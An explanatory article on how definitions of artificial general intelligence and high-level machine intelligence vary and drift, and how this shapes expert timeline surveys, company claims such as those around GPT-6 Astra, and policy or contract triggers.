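# Changing definitions of general AI and their effect on timeline surveys and policy thresholds

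## What a definition of general AI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability, at roughly the human level or above. Forecasters predict when it will arrive, companies make promises about it, and contracts and laws refer to it or to similar terms such as "human-level" AI. No more exact definition is widely accepted, so people who use the term often have different systems in mind.

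An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on the labour market until 2045 may both be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives this hypothetical example. The researcher means the first system with a certain ability, which may never have left the laboratory that built it, while the economist means a change in who works and what work they do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an actual forecast, gives an even earlier date than the researcher's. It expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. One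 company could reach that point in 2027 even if the labour market saw no major effect until 2045.

Agreeing on a definition would not end the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues stress that people who share a definition often reach very different conclusions, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

Three other terms come up often. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a survey term with at least three definitions. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* applies it to machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution,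 whatever its abilities.

### Capability, deployment and social effect

The researcher and the economist are giving dates for different stages of one process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with a given capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products and workflows, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security.

The gaps between these stages vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will face the same delays as earlier technologies, partly because a capable enough system might help deploy itself. So nobody can convert a capability forecast into a labour-market forecast by adding a standard number of years.

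### The choices

To check whether AGI has arrived, someone first has to turn the definition into testable conditions, which forecasters call an operationalization. This requires at least eight decisions: which people the machine must match; which year's human performance sets the standard; which tasks count; what share of those tasks the machine must be able to do; whether physical work is included; how much the machine can cost; whether it must exist, be on sale or be in use; and who decides whether it has met the conditions.

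The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a spring 2026 survey, settles nearly all of these questions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the tests psychologists use on people. It scores an AI system on ten mental abilities, and a score of 100% means AGI. The table compares both with HLMI.

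| Choice | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Grace and colleagues: HLMI | Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people | 90th-percentile professionals in each occupation | "Human workers" | A well-educated adult |
| In what year | 2025 | Open | Open |
| Which tasks | Economically useful tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | All tasks, ignoring aspects where being human is itself an advantage | Tests of ten mental abilities |
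| What share | At least 90% | All | All |
| Physical work | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Cost | Up to five times that of human labour | Below that of human labour | Open |
| Status | On sale | Feasible, even if nobody adopts it | Available for testing |
| Who decides | A majority of the institute's panel | Open | Anyone who runs the tests |

A definition that compares AI with humans has to specify which humans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that matching "humans" could mean matching the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or the average of all humanity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a far lower bar than the 90th-percentile professional. Researchers then have to test real members of the chosen group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises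 the common practice of comparing AI with a "human average" that depends on who happened to take the benchmark, often a small or convenience sample.

These choices also interact. A definition that combines "every task" with "human workers" sets a standard that no single person meets, since nobody is a surgeon, an electrician and a translator at once. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) noted that the first machine to match people at every skill will therefore be much better than people at many. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this by asking only for what one well-educated person can often do and leaving out specialised job skills.

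A definition that demands every economically useful skill can go unmet for a reason that hardly matters. In an example from AI Impacts, machines never fully replace waiters because a few customers still prefer human ones. A threshold such as 90% is more forgiving, but then somebody has to decide how to count, because a tenth of the tasks in a job could easily fill half the working week.

How much cost matters depends on what the definition is for. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level". It may well be for someone worried about what such a machine might do, but an employer would have no use for it.

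Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. For the narrower tasks in their survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task in under a year if it chose to, so a milestone can count as reached before anyone has built such a system. The Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists this difference between "feasible" and "happens" among the points a survey may need to spell out.

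The question of who decides whether a system meets the definition gets the least attention. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Naming a test would have helped, but it would not have fully settled the matter, because scores can depend on how the test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Somebody has to decide which score counts, and the benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

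### One system, opposite verdicts

Imagine a system called Ledger. In every desk-based occupation, it does 92% of the useful tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025. Running it costs four times as much as employing a person. It is on sale, and 55% of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agree that it meets the definition of AGI, so Ledger is AGI by that definition.

Changing any one of several conditions would make Ledger fail, even with its abilities unchanged. It fails if the cost limit falls from five times the cost of human labour to parity. If its running costs halve every year, it will meet the lower limit in two years, so that change alone moves the forecast date by two years. Ledger also fails if the required share rises from 90% to 95%, if the panel needs a two-thirds majority, or if the company withdraws it from sale and keeps it for its own research.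 If physical work counts, it fails and the date depends on robotics.

If the definition compares Ledger with professionals of a later year, those professionals may use Ledger themselves. Ledger would then have to beat people who are using it, which it can do only once they add nothing to its work or make it worse.

Whether a real system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim, but those based on a psychological profile or on efficiency at learning new skills did not. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose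 the definitions and did the scoring, so this is more a worked example than a measurement.

The choices would matter less if AI improved evenly. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a machine that climbed steadily from the level of a schoolchild to that of a PhD graduate might meet every definition at about the same time. Progress has been uneven, however. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, for a total of 57%. Whether a system with such uneven abilities counts as general AI depends heavily on which abilities the definition includes.

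### Four kinds of drift

Definitional drift is a change over time in what people take a term to mean. It happens in four ways, only one of which leaves obvious evidence.

An early survey used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Later surveys kept the term but required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. A chart that joins the two sets of results would make a change in the question look like a change in opinion.

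**Readers interpret the same wording differently.** Like the HLMI question, the FAOL question tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This misreading is understandable because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has happened to workers, and a dedicated round of checking failed to correct it. People have also come to use the word AGI differently. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models.

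**The human baseline moves.** The human baseline is the group of people, at a given time, with whom a machine is compared. People now work with AI, and it is getting hard to measure what they can do without it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem while measuring how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Its experiment requires developers to do about half of their tasks without AI. In the round that began in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because of this requirement, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. Some had also begun to choose different kinds of work to suit AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably explains part of this, and METR was studying productivity, not testing a definition of AGI. But anyone who needs a baseline of people working without AI will run into the same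 refusals.

The work people are paid to do also changes. Once a machine can do a task for almost nothing, employers may stop paying people for it, and the task can drop out of a definition based on economically valuable work. The definition then covers only the tasks machines still do badly. Fixing the year, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with 2025, partly solves this, but the workers used for comparison become more out of date as time passes.

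**The judge can change.** The institute's question depends on whether more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. The panel's membership may change before 2100, and those who stay may become stricter or more lenient, even if the question's wording stays the same. Money can also influence a judge. *Pathways to AGI* suggests that an agreement which ends a company's benefits once AGI arrives may reward delay and vagueness. Aguilera Briones compares a definition from a party with a stake in the answer to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, because the content may be sound but the author is a poor choice of judge.

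### Median dates, aggregate forecasts and triggers

Most published timelines use a median date, the year by which a forecast gives the event a 50% chance. For example, nearly 2,000 people have answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AGI, defined by four conditions, will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, so the median date was 2033.

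An aggregate forecast is a single distribution or date that combines many people's answers, and the result depends on how they are combined. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50% in 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports 2047 for its panel of proven forecasters, and 2050 for its experts, but these are median answers to a question that assumes a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. Someone who held both median expert views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. Their unconditional median date would be around 2057, if we interpolate linearly between the experts' 50% point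 in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065. An aggregate can also shift entirely because different people are forecasting, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out.

A trigger is a condition that, once met, puts a promise, a contract term or a legal duty into effect. A loose definition does more harm in a trigger than in a forecast, because somebody has to act on the result. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues prefer observable triggers, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and would set each trigger at a stage of AI progress that suits its purpose. A safety duty that waits for wide deployment may start too late, because a dangerous ability can do harm before any product goes on sale. Labour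 and education policy can wait for evidence from the job market.

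## How the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has changed

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which examined how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the term for AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. It did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

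That is close to what many people mean by AGI today, but the paper had little influence on the current usage. The people who popularized the term coined it independently a few years later and gave it a looser meaning.

### From a book title to a formula

In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, with the working title *Real AI*. Goertzel explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he never loved the phrase, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

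The book did offer a loose definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term. Under it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and control over itself, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. The definition has no human baseline, so a machine could meet it while being worse than people at nearly everything, and a machine that outperformed people at most jobs could fail it for lack of self-understanding. Goertzel has not changed his mind, and told Musser in 2026 that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

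Legg went on to attempt an exact definition of intelligence itself. With the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. An environment, μ, is anything a computer could simulate that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The Σ adds up the results for every such environment, so Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is a weighted total of its expected rewards.

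Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other gets about 0.0009 from the first and almost nothing from the second. Any real job would take far more than 30 bits to describe, so success at one job hardly affects the score.

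Legg and Hutter justified the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weighting matters because a different one could rank the same agents differently.

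The formula is also hard to apply because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this made it hard to build a test, and instead averaged an agent's results over a random sample of small programs. Even an exact calculation would only rank agents, without setting a score above which an agent counts as an AGI.

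Legg later moved towards comparing machines with people. According to jasmi.news, he said in a 2023 interview that human ability is the most natural "reference machine" for judging how complex a task is.

### Work as the yardstick

Other researchers had always defined the goal by comparison with people. In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" for what he called human-level AI. Machines pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress. A result of 60% would be informative even if nobody agreed on what share counts as success.

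OpenAI's 2018 charter also uses work as the standard but turns it into a yes-or-no question. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is harder to satisfy than Nilsson's test because a machine has to outperform people rather than just do an acceptable job, but easier because "most" work is enough.

The charter does not explain how to count "most". Suppose machines outperform people in occupations that pay 55% of all wages but employ 30% of workers. AGI has arrived if "most" is measured by pay, but it is a long way off if "most" is measured by the number of workers. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, argued in Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that the definition contains a value judgement because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation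 and what a society chooses to reward. The definition also gives little weight to unpaid care or unpaid ethical judgement.

The charter's wording matters because OpenAI tied it to a promise to assist a rival that came close to AGI first, but people sometimes misremember the wording. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, described OpenAI's old definition as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. Replacing the charter's "most" with "all" makes the definition much harder to meet, and makes any later claim by OpenAI look like a bigger retreat than it was.

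### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with a grid. The grid classifies systems by depth, meaning how well they perform compared with people, and by breadth, which separates narrow systems from general ones.

Depth has five levels above "no AI". An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in it. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some of them. Breadth includes the ability to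 learn new skills but not physical work.

Morris and colleagues classified ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and listed no system as "Competent AGI," the level they thought matched most existing definitions of AGI. A reader told that they considered ChatGPT a kind of AGI in 2023 could therefore easily misunderstand them.

"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale from capability, running from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. A system whose capability makes it an "Expert AGI" keeps that rating even if it only answers questions, but it might not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

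A later Google framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. This is a broader requirement than the 2023 definition, under which a Competent AGI needs to handle only "most" tasks. A system with one serious weakness, such as poor long-term memory, might therefore meet the 2023 definition but not the 2026 one.

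The company's founders also use different standards. Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). One test he has proposed, which very few humans could pass, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Legg now forecasts "Minimal AGI", as covered in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses this term for an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, and "full AGI" for one that can also match humanity's rarest achievements. Hassabis's definition is much closer to Legg's full AGI, so Legg's forecast for Minimal AGI should not be read as a forecast for AGI in Hassabis's sense.

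The table compares all these definitions on six of the eight choices involved in defining AGI. None of the definitions specifies the other two, which are the year of the human performance used as a benchmark and the cost of the machine.

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | What share | Physical work | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Anyone whose intelligence the work needs | Industrial and military operations | Essentially all | Open | Usable | Open |
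| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | None | Complex problems, including new ones | "A variety" | Open | Open | Open |
| Nilsson, 2005 | People who do the job now | Jobs people ordinarily do | Reported as a fraction | Included | Able to do the job | Open |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | None | All environments a computer could simulate | All, with more weight on simple ones | No distinction | Open | The formula |
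| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Most | Not excluded | Open | Open |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level, 2023 | Median skilled adult | Cognitive tasks | Most | Left out | Capable, even if not deployed | Open |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Humans, including the most gifted | Cognitive abilities | All | Open | Open | Open |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Typical people | Cognitive tasks | All that people can typically do | Left out | Open | Open |

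The last column is the weakest. Only Legg and Hutter's definition includes a procedure for reaching a verdict, and nobody can carry it out.

### OpenAI's retreat from its own definition

OpenAI has never withdrawn the charter's definition, but its leaders have used several others. In 2023 the company described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". By early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing it as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", which jasmi.news calls a particularly weak definition. Altman's description lowers the 2018 charter's standard from outperforming humans to matching them, and from "most" work to "many fields", so a system could meet it without meeting the charter's definition.

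Altman also began to expect less from AGI. OpenAI had once predicted that AGI could "elevate humanity". In late 2024, Altman guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", as Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. In the summer of 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025), and on a podcast that December he said "we never defined that", according to Windows Central. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, but his remark may be a fair description of how people at OpenAI had come to use the word.

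In the April statement *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he does not define the term. Shortly before Astra's release, he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. In the same interview, he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

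### What Greg Brockman said about Astra

Brockman made his remarks at a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He gave a personal opinion with several qualifications. He thinks "we're there", but OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), he left users to decide whether the model meets the definition.

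He was vaguer about when AGI had arrived. He told reporters that it had come piece by piece, not in the one big moment he had once expected, though Forlini also quotes him as saying it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

One reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which became the headline. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange with the reporter from a report in The New Stack, in which Brockman also calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

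Some reports turned this into a stronger claim. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the view to OpenAI, writing that "the company says" Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told reporters that Astra "qualifies" as AGI, which suggests that he had checked it against a standard. It would have been accurate to report that Brockman believes AGI has arrived, but OpenAI made no formal finding, and none of these reports shows him applying the charter's definition or any other.

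OpenAI's published results would not have been enough to apply the charter's definition anyway. Abdullahi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That is a strong result, but it doesn't establish whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

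### Does the bar rise or fall?

There are two popular accounts of how the meaning of AGI changes. In the first, people make the definition stricter whenever a machine meets it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized it by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. Musser describes the field redrawing the boundary between human and machine after computers won at chess and Go, and again after the rise of chatbots. In the second account, companies loosen the definition so they can claim to have met it.

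The origin of the term AGI only partly supports the AI effect. The title *Real AI* was for people who thought chess programs had missed the point. But Goertzel then dropped it, accepted that narrow programs counted as AI, and found a new name for the older, larger goal. Something similar may now be happening to AGI, since Altman says that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

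Google's definitions are better evidence of goalpost-moving. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* requires more breadth than *Levels of AGI* did three years earlier, and Hassabis's general relativity test would exclude almost every human. But researchers may instead have learned from impressive systems with odd gaps that "most tasks" was too crude a standard. Either explanation would produce a stricter definition, so it is hard to tell which is right.

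Researchers can introduce new tests without raising the standard for AGI. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knows and has practised. He has kept that definition as models have mastered successive sets of puzzles and harder sets have replaced them. Some sceptics' demands are not new either. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Definitions based on matching all human cognitive abilities have always included what an eight-year-old can do.

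The evidence that companies lower the bar comes mainly from OpenAI, where the wording changed between 2018 and 2025. The motive is harder to establish. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of the Astra launch. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman used it as one. Both explanations are plausible but inferred from the company's interests. Altman's behaviour doesn't fit them well, because a chief executive who wanted to profit from reaching AGI would have little reason to call the term irrelevant. Calling it irrelevant would make more sense if he wanted to avoid being held to the charter's definition, but nobody has shown that either.

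Commercial interest also does not predict how other companies use the term. Google has as much to gain from announcing AGI as OpenAI does, but Hassabis uses one of the strictest definitions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term as too "religious" and prefers "powerful AI", according to jasmi.news.

Some of the least demanding definitions of AGI come from people making a philosophical argument. In a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, Agüera y Arcas of Google based his early date for AGI on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He separates generality from level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He works for a company that sells AI, but his definition is close to the original contrast between general and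 narrow AI, so it could be a return to the old meaning as much as a dilution. Academic writers have stretched the term too. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) proposed three levels of AGI and put the systems of the day at the lowest, "Embryonic AGI", in many domains.

Both accounts are therefore right about some people, but neither describes the whole field. OpenAI's wording became easier to satisfy, while parts of Google's became harder. Goertzel's view of the human level has barely changed since the 2000s.

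### The case for a loose term

A vague term may be harmless if it only has to name a research goal. Goertzel wanted to bring together people who hoped to build broadly capable machines. At the time, he told Musser, anyone who talked about real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase". These people could agree on the direction of their research without agreeing on its endpoint. *agi (disambiguation)* takes a similar view. It treats AGI as a shared aspiration and states an intention to keep using "building AGI" as shorthand for an outlook.

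The history of AI supports this argument, since researchers went from programs that played a single game to systems like Astra without agreeing on what AGI meant. Agreeing on a definition early might even have slowed them down. The 2007 formula would have given them a target they could not calculate, and the definition in Goertzel's book would have led them to look for self-understanding, which few current tests are meant to measure.

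Legg and Veness argued that researchers would have no reliable way to measure progress toward generally intelligent machines until someone defined intelligence more precisely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* makes the same complaint and adds that this makes it harder for policymakers to govern AI well. Researchers have largely avoided the problem by measuring narrower abilities, such as whether a model can prove a theorem or fix software, which they can do without deciding whether the model is an AGI.

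Musser says the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment, yet investors and legislators outside the laboratory who hear "Welcome to the AGI era" often can't easily tell which of these definitions the speaker means. Vagueness does even more harm when the term triggers legal consequences. Brockman could call AGI a "spiritual concept" in September 2026 partly because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on it. While the old clause was in force, the same reporter's question would have been a legal one.

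## Human-level and high-level machine intelligence in expert surveys

Researchers have surveyed experts about the arrival of human-level AI for more than fifty years, and most of these researchers wrote their own description of the event. Even the abbreviation HLMI has had at least four meanings.

### Polls before 2012

In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his figures: nobody chose 5 years, 1% chose 10, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50.

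Those shares add up to only 62%, and Michie did not explain the rest, so the poll does not give a reliable median. If the missing 38% skipped the question, the median was 50 years, or about 2022. If they thought it would take more than 50 years or never happen, the median was later than 2022.

AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, brought together many prominent AI researchers, including every living participant in the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The organisers asked when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", which is close to the wording of the 1955 Dartmouth proposal. Of the 123 people who voted, 23 chose a date within 50 years, 50 chose a later one and 50 said never, so the median answer was after 2056.

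The same audience was more hopeful about a related question, with 44 of 89 voters expecting that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought. The two votes are consistent because understanding has to come before building, and a machine missing one ability would fail a test of "every other aspect" of intelligence.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel split AGI into milestones when they surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build it. The median participant gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. AI can already pass third-grade exams, so the first date was too late.

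The Turing test date is harder to judge because it is unclear which test the participants had in mind. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that when some participants asked, the researchers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, because a chatbot might trick its way through a five-minute one. AI Impacts infers that the researchers meant a test of ordinary social conversation, whereas Müller and Bostrom thought they meant a test of all intelligent human behaviour, which would be far harder. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably unusually optimistic about when it will arrive.

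HLMI first meant *human-level* machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, defined this as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They collected 35 forms at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, but individual answers ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it was impossible. They called the poll informal and advised readers to take it with "a large grain of salt". They also used HLMI and AGI interchangeably, and one of their charts shows answers to the HLMI question as estimates for AGI.

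### Why Müller and Bostrom coined a new term

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people and got 170 replies. They avoided existing terms, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because these might associate the survey with a particular group and put other experts off. They thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and would also meet resistance. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...".

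The new name had the same initials as the one in Bostrom's 2011 survey, and the two were soon confused. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* cites Bostrom for the statement that participants had forecast "human-level machine intelligence", the phrase Müller and Bostrom had avoided in the questionnaire.

The definition also caused problems. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to answer anyway. The two later regretted not defining "most" and not specifying whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

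The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. The mean was 2081, because a few people gave very late dates, and both figures leave out seven people who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom had approached four groups, and their medians differed even though everyone had the same definition:

- People who had attended conferences on AGI and its risks said 2040. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies.
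- People from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI said 2048.
- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence said 2050, as did a group drawn from the most-cited authors in AI.

The summary by AI Impacts gives 2040 for the most-cited authors, but the paper gives 2050. The 2040 figure would remove the gap between these authors and the AGI enthusiasts. The paper is also easy to mistake for a recent one, because Müller uploaded it to a preprint server in August 2025, more than twelve years after the experts answered.

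### A harder test under the same name

AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. Like Müller and Bostrom, it used the term "high-level machine intelligence" and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But its definition was much stricter. Machines had to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, whereas Müller and Bostrom had required them to carry out "most professions" equally well and had not mentioned cost.

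Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that the 2023 questions were nearly identical to those in the earlier surveys. The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 therefore reflects a change in what researchers expected or in who replied, not in the wording of the question.

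A change in who replied probably explains little of the drop in forecast timelines between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to the rest. Grace and colleagues also found a statistically significant drop when they compared people who had answered the same version of the question. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more obvious reason for researchers to change their minds.

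Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team tested questions by asking people to explain aloud what they thought the wording meant. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Despite the testing, answers still depended on how the question was framed. In the same survey, the forecast for full automation of labor, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 69 years later than the forecast for HLMI.

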